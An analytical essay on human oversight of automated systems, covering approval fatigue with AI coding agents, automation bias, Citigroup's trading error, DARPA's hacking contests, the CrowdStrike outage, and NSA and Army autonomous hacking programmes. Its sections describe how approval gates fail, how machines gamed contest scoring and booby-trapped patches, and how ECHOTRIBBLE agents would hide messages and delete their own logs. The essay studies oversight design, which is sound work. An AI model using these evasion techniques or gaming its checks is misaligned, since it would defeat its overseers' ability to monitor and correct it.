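| Hard blocks at order entry | Software | $248 billion |
| Pop-up with 711 warnings | Trader | None |
| Final confirmation of about $196 billion | Trader | None |
| Rejection for missing data or closed markets | Software | $7 billion |
| Suspensions after selling began | Software | $163 billion |
| Real-time monitoring | Two teams | None |
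| Cancellation at 09:10:30 | Trader | At least $23 billion |

The automatic checks stopped about 94% of the order by value, but the $24.6 billion that got past all of them was still over 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup actually sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. The damage was limited partly because the trading program was spreading its sales over the whole day, which left time for a person to notice.

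One more hard block, on the total value of a basket, would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. Staff had loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the COVID pandemic in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. People therefore need to review automatic limits repeatedly, though they can do so when they are not under time pressure.

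The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because regulators publish notices about errors that got through, not about the times a trader read a warning and cancelled. The successful check also relied on different evidence. The pop-ups required the trader to approve an order that the trader already believed was correct. The risk system showed what the bank had actually sold, which contradicted a specific expectation, and nobody had to read 711 lines to see the discrepancy.

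### Approval fatigue

Citigroup had been warned about its pop-ups. In November 2020, another trader on the same desk clicked through one in a smaller incident and explained that traders often got that pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. The same year, the bank's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

Approval fatigue is people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve when they are repeatedly asked for permission. It is now easy to measure because many programmers work with AI agents that ask before they act. One such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most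 of the requests were probably harmless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but did not know on what. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session.

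Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. But the requests were few and in plain language, and more than a third were bad.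 Anthropic's testers faced one bad request among many, which is probably closer to watching for a rare intrusion.

Fatigue also leads people to remove the check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do to the files (some reports fell into both groups). A command that runs a script may look routine even though the script could do anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An organisation that relaxes its controls because reviewers keep approving requests may wrongly assume that they trust the agent more.

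### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from about 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A deceiver could also build trust with accurate information before supplying false information, as the Double-Cross agents did when they earned Germany's trust with true reports.

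Soldiers may resist the bias better than civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice and let them change their answer. After adjusting for differences such as skill and AI experience, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for 702 civilians of similar age and education. Training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it, and the civilians had taken the test three years before the cadets.

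Reviewers can also be too sceptical. Kahn and colleagues found that participants in both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, much more often than they followed wrong advice. They cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

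The frequency of automation bias outside the laboratory is less certain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four others. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, whereas all four of the others used experts doing realistic work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes the earlier evidence on time pressure as mixed, so speed is not always to blame. Reviewers need more time for many checks, but it may not make them less trusting.

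The effort of checking seems to matter more consistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. This is a problem for intelligence work, because the adversary may hold the best evidence for checking a report.

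### Redundant or empty review

A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a reviewer who independently redoes the machine's work removes much of the reason for using the machine. But without redoing it, the reviewer has little basis for approval, so the review causes delay without adding much safety. That delay could be decisive against an opponent whose systems act without human approval.

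In one of the article's examples, which involves no AI, Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain cloud systems for the US government. Because Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, it hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. In counterintelligence terms, the escorts were the safeguard against hostile changes. But they were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering, so they could not have recognised a hostile change.

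A more contested example is Israel's Lavender targeting system. The Cipher Brief cites reports that officers approved its targets faster than they could verify them. Kahn and colleagues consider the early claim that officers had only seconds to decide probably incorrect, and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the important human decision was made in the rule review that set this threshold.

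The dilemma is less severe when checking a task is easier than doing it. Dividing a basket among 349 shares is laborious, but comparing its total with $58 million takes a second. Interfaces can make other checks easier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless alone, such as sending an approved auditor a file that an agent has filled with data the user said not to share. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four interfaces. They approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, and 24% when the screen also showed the user's original instruction and the combined effect of the agent's steps.

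With the better layout, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, which would roughly double the number of reviewers needed, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from supplying more facts. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the study was too small to establish that the better layout reduced them further. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises other research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer easier than doing the task. Asking people to decide before they saw the machine's answer also helped.

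But software can often make the checks that take a person only a second. A limit on basket size would have caught Citigroup's error without human attention. Hossain and colleagues' tracking software, which supplied the facts on the screen, could also block actions by itself. In a separate test with one agent, this reduced completed unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5%. In intelligence work, easy checks can also fail to detect deception. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a summary matches a stolen document, but if the document is a decoy, an accurate summary serves the deceiver's purpose.

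A better defence of human review is that people catch errors of a different kind. The Cipher Brief accepts this, saying that reviewers catch obvious mistakes that AI is structurally bad at recognising, though it thinks such mistakes are becoming rarer. The benefit of adding a reviewer to an automated check is

extra protection = share of harmful actions the machine misses × share of those the reviewer catches.

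In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (11%), and the testers caught six of those 116 (about 5%). Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89% to only 89.6%. At their overall rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about sixteen of the classifier's misses. The shortfall could be chance with numbers this small, but the result is no evidence that people were especially good at spotting what the classifier missed.

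The Citigroup trader is a better example of what people can add. The trader knew that the sale was supposed to offset part of a particular client's deal, which the bank's software had no record of. An intelligence officer may similarly know why a source would never have had access to a certain document. Such knowledge helps only if the reviewer sees the result in a form that would reveal a conflict with it.

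The Cipher Brief recommends slowing the system or narrowing its scope until the reviewer has a genuine role. Narrowing can fail if it only reduces the number of questions. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them, but Yan did not establish why.

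Narrowing human review seems more promising when it moves the review to a more informative point. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, against 3% of its requests for individual actions. They surely rejected some plans over taste rather than danger, but they were evidently reading them. At Knight, nobody could have reviewed four million trades, but a second technician could have checked eight servers before the new programme began. The SEC concluded that this check could have prevented the episode.

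A narrowed review has the same weakness against an adversary as a predictable audit. Where no genuine review is possible, The Cipher Brief recommends admitting that the decision is automatic and designing controls and accountability to match. Responsibility then lies more with the people who built the system and set its limits than with the person who clicked "OK". At Citigroup, that would include whoever left the price limit at 15% for two years and whoever decided that London did not need the block that New York already had.

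## Automated cyber defence: the Cyber Grand Challenge and the CrowdStrike outage

Knight and Citigroup both had staff who could have stopped the software sooner. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 hacking contest, the organisers deliberately gave nobody that power. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted to see computers find and repair software flaws without help. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August, where they could only watch once play began. DARPA (2016) called the final the world's first all-machine hacking tournament.

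### One round of the contest

The final used 82 small network programs that no team had seen before, each with an exploitable flaw. Every machine ran its own copies of the programs and had to keep them working while attacking its rivals' copies. The final lasted 96 rounds of at least five minutes each.

A machine first looked for an input that crashed a program. The usual method was fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. Fuzzing rarely gets past checks such as passwords, so teams combined it with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out what value would satisfy each check. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) credits fuzzing with 67% of the flaws found by Mayhem, the winning machine, though symbolic execution had often reached the right part of the program first.

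The machine then had to prove the flaw with a working attack. One type of attack, which represented taking control of a computer, crashed the program while the processor held values that the machine had agreed with the organisers' system. The other, which represented stealing data, extracted four consecutive bytes from a secret area of memory. The organisers' system launched the attack against the chosen rivals in the next round.

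To protect its own copy, a machine could submit a patched version. The organisers' system took that service offline for one round and let every rival download the patch, to study it or adopt it. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who designed the scoring, wanted this lost round to imitate the cost of downtime in real networks. For each program, a machine's score in a round was

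score = 100 × availability × security × attack.

The availability score ran from 0 to 1. The organisers tested whether a patched program still worked and how much time and memory it used, and counted the worse result. A patch could add up to 5% to running time or memory without penalty, but one that broke the program scored zero. The security score was 2 if no rival's attack succeeded and 1 if any did. The attack score rose from 1 to 2 with the share of the six rivals that the machine successfully attacked.

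These rules made patching expensive. Leaving attack points aside, an untouched program earned 200 points in a quiet round and 100 in a round when an attack succeeded. Patching a program that nobody was attacking therefore cost 200 points, and even a perfect patch recovered only 100 for each successful attack it prevented. It paid only if

chance of attack × rounds under attack > 2.

Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs, about 24%, so an early patch gained more points than it lost, on average, only if the attacks would have lasted more than eight rounds. Patching a program already under attack lost only 100 points, which a good patch regained in one round.

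### How a broken machine won

Mechanical Phish, which finished third, patched almost everything. Its builders had assumed that rivals would exploit about 70% of the programs. As Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, recounts, the machine produced 78 patches but had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In earlier tests fewer than 2% of patches had failed, so the team had dropped detailed testing. The rounds offline alone cost about 17,000 points. Team Shellphish later recalculated its score for other strategies:

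| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patched almost every program (actual result) | 254,452 | Third |
| Never patched, but attacked | 267,065 | Second |
| Patched each program only after attacking it | 271,506 | First |
| Neither patched nor attacked | 255,678 | Third |

Mayhem won with 270,042 points despite a fault that stopped it receiving data quickly enough. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) analysed the scores and found that Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. From round 71 to round 94, its score exactly matched what an idle machine would have earned. It had built its lead earlier, exploiting ten programs by round 49. It had also patched only ten of its own programs, so it lost few points to downtime.

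Both calculations may overstate how well an idle machine would have done. Some attacks may have failed, or never been launched, only because every rival had patched the flaw, and these could have worked against a machine that never patched. fuzyll did not test for this, and Team Shellphish doubts that teams held back many attacks, since Mayhem had patched so few programs. fuzyll defends the contest's design, arguing that the result mostly showed how incomplete the machines were. That seems fair, but the rules also contributed. In the qualifying round, the organisers attacked every program through flaws they knew about, so a machine that did nothing scored zero, but they did not do this in the final.

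When Mechanical Phish patched a program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped too, because the organisers' measurements of one service could affect another. The machine had a preset rule to withdraw any patch that performed badly and no person to overrule it, so it withdrew all of them. Its score fell from 2,792 points to 1,048 in the next round and did not recover until round 43. Each withdrawal was sensible on its own, as was each trading firm's decision when the firms paused together in 2010. A person who saw every service slow down just after one change might have suspected a common cause, and would have had time to act because rounds lasted five minutes.

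### Traps inside the patches

Because rivals could download every patch, teams put traps in their patches. One team added a decoy flaw to most of its patched programs. The flaw was easy to find and exploit on the systems that researchers commonly use to analyse software, but it was unreachable on the contest's hardware, which handled one processor instruction differently. *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event* (Thompson, 2018) found that some rivals gave up working attacks to pursue the decoy. But the team's own services crashed repeatedly, apparently because of a bug in the code that hid the flaw, and this lowered their availability scores.

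Team Shellphish describes several tricks in its own patches. One sent the secret memory to an output channel that rivals could not read, in the hope that their analysis software would mistake this for a usable leak. Another was a false back door that appeared to let an attacker take control but scrambled the attacker's values with a random number. A third made QEMU, a program for running software on a simulated computer, freeze while calculating the square root of a malformed number. It was meant for rival machines, but it also broke the organisers' live display of the contest for human spectators.

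The patches also contained a real back door, in case a rival copied one of the patches. If a patched program received the right four bytes, it replied with one of about 524,000 puzzles. Mechanical Phish could look up the answer in a table prepared beforehand, but a rival could not work it out within the contest's ten-second limit. Price and colleagues learned from interviews that several teams had planted back doors, but no machine adopted a patch that contained one.

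The traps discouraged inspection. Team Shellphish did not dare run its heavier analysis on rivals' patches and knew of no team that had. The decoy's success suggests at least one team did, but Price and colleagues found no case of a machine exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced. Letting opponents examine each patch was supposed to expose bad ones, but booby traps made that examination dangerous. An intelligence service that runs captured files through automated analysis faces a similar risk.

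Machines could also hide real attacks among useless ones, because the rules allowed ten attacks per round on each rival service and did not penalise failures. One machine tried to guess the contents of the secret memory and was right once. At least two other times, it replaced a working attack with a guess.

People had designed the deceptive traps, and Computerworld reported that the machines applied preset policies. Today's language models can write plausible decoys for situations their operators did not foresee, which leaves less for a person to approve in advance.

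### Oversight before the start

Humans oversaw the Cyber Grand Challenge final almost entirely by reviewing its rules. The organisers chose the programs, the scoring and the limits on attacks, then separated the machines from outside networks with an air gap. The machines could not attack each other or install patches directly. They had to submit both attacks and patches to the organisers' system, which controlled when attacks ran.

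Another barrier was that the programs ran on a stripped-down operating system with only seven system calls (the requests a program can make to the operating system). GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, an account by the second-placed team, points out that this would have made the machines useless if they had somehow escaped.

Price and colleagues had looked for ways to abuse the scoring by imagining teams that only attacked, only defended or did nothing, but they missed some. After scoring, one team's attacks left the victim's computer running an endless loop, which could slow its other services. Other teams deleted data and calculations that the organisers had added as padding, then used the saved time and memory for broad defences that the scoring was meant to discourage. The organisers had also kept the exact performance formula secret to stop teams exploiting it. Some teams modelled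 it wrongly, and most avoided network filters because they could not estimate the penalty.

Capable people with years to prepare reviewed the rules but did not predict how the machines would play. The mistakes led only to lost points because the isolation did not depend on good predictions. The organisers also published the data from every round, which made an unusually good inquiry possible afterwards. A live network offers neither advantage in full, since a defence cut off from the computers it protects cannot defend them.

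### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2025

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, moved closer to live systems. Its machines used language models to find and repair flaws in ordinary open-source software and no longer attacked each other. Trail of Bits (2025), whose machine came second in the August 2025 final, notes that the rules again banned human interaction and rewarded speed and accuracy.

The organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the machines found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), at an average of 45 minutes per patch and about $152 per successful task. Another DARPA account gives rates of 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63 flaws rather than 70. It gives rates of 37% and 25% for the semi-final a year earlier, so both rates more than doubled in a year by either account.

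The machines also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. For three of the 11 patched flaws, the machines had produced no working attack, so a reviewer could not check those patches by rerunning an attack.

Language models have improved greatly since the 2025 results, so those results are a poor guide to the limits of automated patching. They are more useful for predicting where delays will occur. If software can write a repair in 45 minutes or less, a day spent deciding whether to release it becomes most of the wait, and the case for skipping that step grows stronger. CrowdStrike had skipped much of that step for one kind of update, and no AI-written code was involved.

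### The CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024 a faulty Falcon update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CRN's *CrowdStrike Says Bug In Validation Process Led To Massive Outage* reports that CrowdStrike released the update just after midnight US Eastern time.

Falcon's software on each machine, the sensor, received two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose which of their machines would install them. The Stack notes that the other kind, "Rapid Response Content", did not go through these steps. CrowdStrike sent out these small files, which described new signs of attack, quickly to keep up with intruders. They contained configuration data rather than program code, which may be why the company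 thought them safer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company had added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Its definition listed 21 values to compare, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every update accepted anything for the 21st value, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July an update required a specific 21st value, and the sensor crashed Windows by reading past the end of its list of 20.

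Several checks had missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field. The Content Validator, software that approved each update before release, assumed that the sensor would supply 21 items. The sensor did not check that an item existed before trying to read it. CrowdStrike cites trust in the validator and the success of four earlier updates of the same type, released between March and April, among its reasons for proceeding. Those successes were weak evidence because none of the four updates had used the faulty part.

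A human reviewer would probably have approved the file too. It contained a reasonable detection rule in a field that officially existed, and the error was in other code written months earlier. Running the update on a few real machines would have tested it without relying on the validator's assumption. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing updates in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to successively larger ones, with time to check for problems at each stage. It also fixed the count, added the missing check to the sensor and gave customers more control over when updates arrive.

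CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which was quick for a human organisation. This protected machines that had not yet downloaded the file but did not help those that had already crashed, because the file was still on their disks. Falcon's driver, which runs inside the core of Windows, loads early during startup to catch malicious software that also starts early. An affected machine could therefore restart, read the same file and crash again before it received a correction. Somebody usually had to start it in a recovery mode and delete the file. At fifteen minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take over two million hours. By 29 July about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

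At Citigroup, the trader's cancellation ended the sales. CrowdStrike's staff were also able to stop distributing the update, but each machine that had already crashed needed a repair that they could not perform remotely.

### When to wait

A staged release creates a review point between the early group of machines and everyone else. The price is that everyone else goes without the new protection in the meantime. For each machine that waits, the delay is worth accepting if

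chance the update is bad × chance the early group reveals it × cost of a crash > delay × chance per hour of an attack the update would stop × cost of an attack.

The number of waiting machines cancels out because it multiplies both sides. Suppose one update in 10,000 is bad, the early group would reveal the fault 95% of the time, and a crash costs $500 per machine. Staging then saves an average of nearly five cents per machine. If an attack costs $50,000 and hits one machine in ten million each hour, each hour of delay costs half a cent per machine, so waiting up to nine and a half hours is worthwhile. During an outbreak that hits one machine in 100,000 each hour, the limit falls to just under six minutes. These figures are invented, but they show how strongly the answer depends on whether the attack is already under way. The same was true in the Cyber Grand Challenge, where patching before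 an attack usually lost more points than it saved.

The calculation probably understates the case for waiting. A bad update can hit all of an organisation's machines at once, leaving nobody a spare computer to work on and more repairs than staff can handle. If one crash costs $500, a hospital that loses every computer on the same morning loses far more than $500 per machine. A fast-spreading attack can also hit every machine at once, so the calculation also understates the cost of late protection against such an attack.

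How long to wait before releasing an update more widely also depends on the fault. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed machines soon after they received it, so a few minutes with a small early group would probably have revealed the problem. If the first group had been 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Detecting a rarer fault takes a larger group. A fault that affects one in 1,000 machines at random has a 37% chance of affecting none in a group of 1,000. A rule that blocks legitimate software may take days to notice if an accounts department uses that software only when it closes its books.

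If an update crashes machines in the early group, the release can pause automatically when they stop reporting, and staff can then look for the cause. This makes a short staged release practical even in an emergency. Skipping the staged release makes sense only when the expected harm from a few more minutes without protection exceeds that from a bad update, as it might when a destructive attack is already spreading through the network. If the possible fault is subtle and no attack is under way, people have time to examine the results before the release continues.

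An adversary can also exploit the review point. An intruder on a machine in the early group could read a new detection rule and change methods before the rest of the network received it, much as the contest's machines could study a patch before it took effect. The intruder might also deliberately crash a few early machines to trigger the pause and leave the others unprotected. Choosing a different early group at random for each update makes both tactics harder, and so does keeping the old defences running during the review. Letting customers choose their own delay helps those a crash would harm most, but if every customer waits for others to go first, the early group will be too small to be a useful test.

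## Automated state hacking: from the NSA's implants to the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE

DARPA and CrowdStrike published detailed accounts of how their systems behaved. Governments seldom publish such accounts of their own hacking, so outsiders rely mostly on leaks. The fullest leaks are of documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers. Most of these documents date from about 2009 to 2013, and the agency has surely changed its systems since.

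### TURBINE and the shortage of operators

An implant is software that an intruder hides on a computer to control it or copy its data. In 2004 the NSA managed only 100 to 150 implants, and within six to eight years it had tens of thousands. These figures come from The Intercept's *How the NSA Plans to Infect ‘Millions’ of Computers with Malware*, a March 2014 report based on files from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to an NSA presentation from August 2009, "Human 'drivers' limit ability for large-scale exploitation." If one such operator can manage 20 implants, 150 implants need eight operators, 100,000 need 5,000 and a million need 50,000.

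The NSA's solution was TURBINE, a system for controlling implants in groups. An operator could ask for "all details about application X" without knowing where each computer kept them. A component called the Expert System selected the tools for extracting data from each infected machine.

TURBINE also helped install implants. A network of sensors called TURMOIL monitored internet traffic for selectors, such as email addresses or the cookies that identify a browser. When a target visited a website that the NSA could exploit, the sensors alerted TURBINE, which sent malicious data to the target's computer within a fraction of a second. In one version, the data seemed to come from Facebook. The malicious data had to arrive before the website's real reply, which left no time for an approval gate.

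A person could still intervene earlier, when somebody chose the selectors. This rule review settles whom the system will attack before anyone knows the circumstances of a particular attack. A selector identifies an account or a device, which someone other than the intended target may be using. The account or device doesn't have to belong to a suspect, either. In an internal post titled "I hunt sys admins", an NSA operative recommended attacking network administrators because their computers gave access to other people's communications. Matt Blaze, a surveillance and cryptography expert at the University of Pennsylvania, asked how the NSA controlled the system and how anyone could know that it was attacking only the intended targets.

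The published files are good evidence that TURBINE existed and of what the NSA wanted from it, but they don't answer Blaze. The Intercept drew on several internal documents, one of which is also catalogued by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. The documents indicate that TURBINE had been running in some form since at least July 2010. The NSA hoped to control "millions" of implants, whereas earlier reports from the Snowden files put the number deployed at 85,000 to 100,000. The files are a poor guide to what approvals the NSA required, because engineers describing a control system had little reason to record them. The NSA declined to answer questions about its implants, but said it collected signals intelligence only for foreign intelligence or counterintelligence purposes.

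### Territorial Dispute, an exception referral

Valuable computers attract several spies. In March 2014 the security firm Kaspersky Lab found tools from six groups on one machine at a Middle Eastern research institute. One set belonged to the NSA, and others probably came from British, French and Israeli services. Sharing a machine is dangerous for an intruder, because a rival can steal its tools, watch it work, or get both of them caught through carelessness.

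An NSA team called Territorial Dispute wrote scripts that searched hacked machines for other services' tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the scripts in 2017 with many other NSA tools. Researchers led by Boldizsár Bencsáth at CrySyS Lab in Hungary then spent a year matching the scripts to known hacking groups. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) describes their findings and adds interviews with unnamed intelligence officials. The evidence for what the scripts did is strong because anyone can read them, but the account of how operators used them depends more on the officials.

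The scripts are a rare documented case of exception referral in espionage. A match with any of at least 45 numbered signatures, each for a different hacking operation, triggered a referral. Most signatures consisted of only two to five telltale signs, such as a file name, a snippet of code or a changed system setting. An official said a few good signs were enough to identify a group.

Each important match came with an instruction. One read "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK". Another was to seek help as soon as possible because the malware was dangerous, and a third was to seek help because the tool was friendly. Only the instructions to seek help referred the case to someone else. An operator instructed to pull back had nothing to decide, so that instruction worked more like an automatic pause that a person carried out.

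Operators knew too little to decide much anyway. A former official said they had to run the scripts but "don't know what any of the things are". They were kept uninformed to protect secrets. Signature 8, for example, searched for Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, an operation few people at the NSA knew about. Operators therefore failed the tests of evidence and competence, and the useful reviewer was whoever answered their call for help. The Intercept does not identify these reviewers, but they must have had access to secrets that the operators lacked.

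Even a well-informed specialist would start with the same two to five signs, and waiting for an answer was risky because the NSA's tools remained on the same machine as a rival's. Withdrawing protected the tools but gave up access to the machine. Since several services tend to hack the most valuable machines, the signs that prompted withdrawal were most likely to appear where the NSA had the most to lose by leaving.

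Nobody has published evidence that a rival exploited these scripts, but their design suggests how one could. A defender could scatter harmless fragments of well-known malware across its own computers to scare the NSA away. Suppose 1,000 of its machines interest the NSA and 50 really contain a third country's tools. If the defender plants fragments on another 450, only 50 of the 500 matches are genuine. Operators who obey every warning abandon 450 safe machines, and specialists who check each one get ten times as many calls. If they start ignoring warnings, they may miss the 50 genuine ones. If an unexplained connection stops soon after a fragment appears, the defender also gets a clue that the NSA may have been behind it.

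Forgers can also imitate technical evidence well enough to confuse experts. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a header copied from North Korean malware. Kaspersky's researchers recognised the header as a forgery only after close examination. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

A rival could instead avoid the trigger by changing the few signs in its signature. Both tricks require a good guess at what the list contains. The Shadow Brokers' leak made guessing much easier, because each service could search the scripts for its own tools. A better trigger would require evidence that is hard to fake, such as a rival's implant actively communicating with its owner, which would also give the specialist more than a file name to examine.

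### Fourth-party collection

A rival on the same machine can also be useful to an intelligence service. Fourth-party collection means taking what another service has already stolen, without that service's consent. The collector can copy the stolen files on the victim's computer, intercept them on the way out or break into the server where the thief stores them. The Intercept reports that the NSA wanted to observe what foreign hackers were stealing and how. The hackers' presence also helped the agency find valuable machines in regions it knew little about.

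This confuses attribution because the service that broke in may not be the only one that benefits. If service B reads files on service A's server, the victim finds only A's tools and has no reason to suspect B. If B also takes over A's implants, even new activity on the victim's network points to A. In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the NSA reported that Turla, a group widely linked to Russia, had used Iranian hackers' tools and servers for its own spying. The Iranians almost certainly did not know about it. A victim relying on the technical evidence alone could have retaliated against Iran for a Russian operation.

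The collector can also mislead itself. Suppose A steals a decoy and B copies it from A. An analyst in B's country may then treat A's interest in the file as a sign that it is genuine, or count the two services' reports as separate confirmation even though both come from the same false file. Several of Germany's wartime agents similarly repeated stories that the same British committee had approved. To catch these errors, a release review must establish how each copy was obtained as well as whether the copies agree.

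### MonsterMind

In a 2014 WIRED interview with James Bamford, Snowden described an NSA programme called MonsterMind. Its software would monitor traffic entering the United States for patterns associated with cyberattacks and automatically block attacks when they began. It might also strike back with no person involved. Snowden objected that attackers often route traffic through computers in other countries, so an automatic counterattack could hit an innocent party. Monitoring would also require access to nearly all private communications arriving from abroad.

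MonsterMind is much less well documented than TURBINE or Territorial Dispute. No leaked document describing its design has become public, and Snowden's account does not establish that the NSA ever built the part that strikes back. The objection is still useful because it distinguishes blocking traffic from striking back, and mistakes in the two have very different consequences. A network operator who blocks the wrong address can unblock it, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital's computers. If the other side also retaliates automatically, the mistake could begin a flash war.

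### ECHOTRIBBLE in 2026

TURBINE automated the handling of implants but, as far as the files show, people still wrote its procedures in advance. The US Army now wants AI agents that work out more of the procedure themselves. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed details of ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme for agents that would navigate a network autonomously while "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". A document for potential contractors lists offensive missions as the main focus. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

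Much of the material was public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found records on the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a nonprofit that runs the effort with the command's technology centre. According to these records, the tool must "operate with minimal human oversight" and work on air-gapped (isolated) systems. In an example on one slide, the software on a single infected laptop detects an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC nearby and produces a version of itself for each.

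Companies submitted 65 white papers, and the organisers chose one bid on 8 October 2026. The slides scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, some six months after the start of work. If the six months run from the October decision, the prototype would arrive in April 2027 at the earliest. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, stresses it is unclear whether the project has produced any working tool. The documents show what the Army asked for, and a contractor may deliver less.

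Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's reporting, gives further details of the contractor documents. The Army could give the agents "predefined triggers" that determine what and where to attack. The agents would report back as little as possible, hide any messages they had to send and effectively delete themselves afterwards.

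These requirements would remove most of the points at which a person could intervene. An agent on an isolated network cannot ask for approval or refer an exception. On a connected network it could, but the defender's software might detect any message it sent, so oversight would make the agent harder to hide. Deleting the agent could also destroy the log needed for a sample audit or a later inquiry. The main remaining check would be the review of the agent's rules before launch. Speed is therefore only one reason for minimal oversight here, and may not be the main one.

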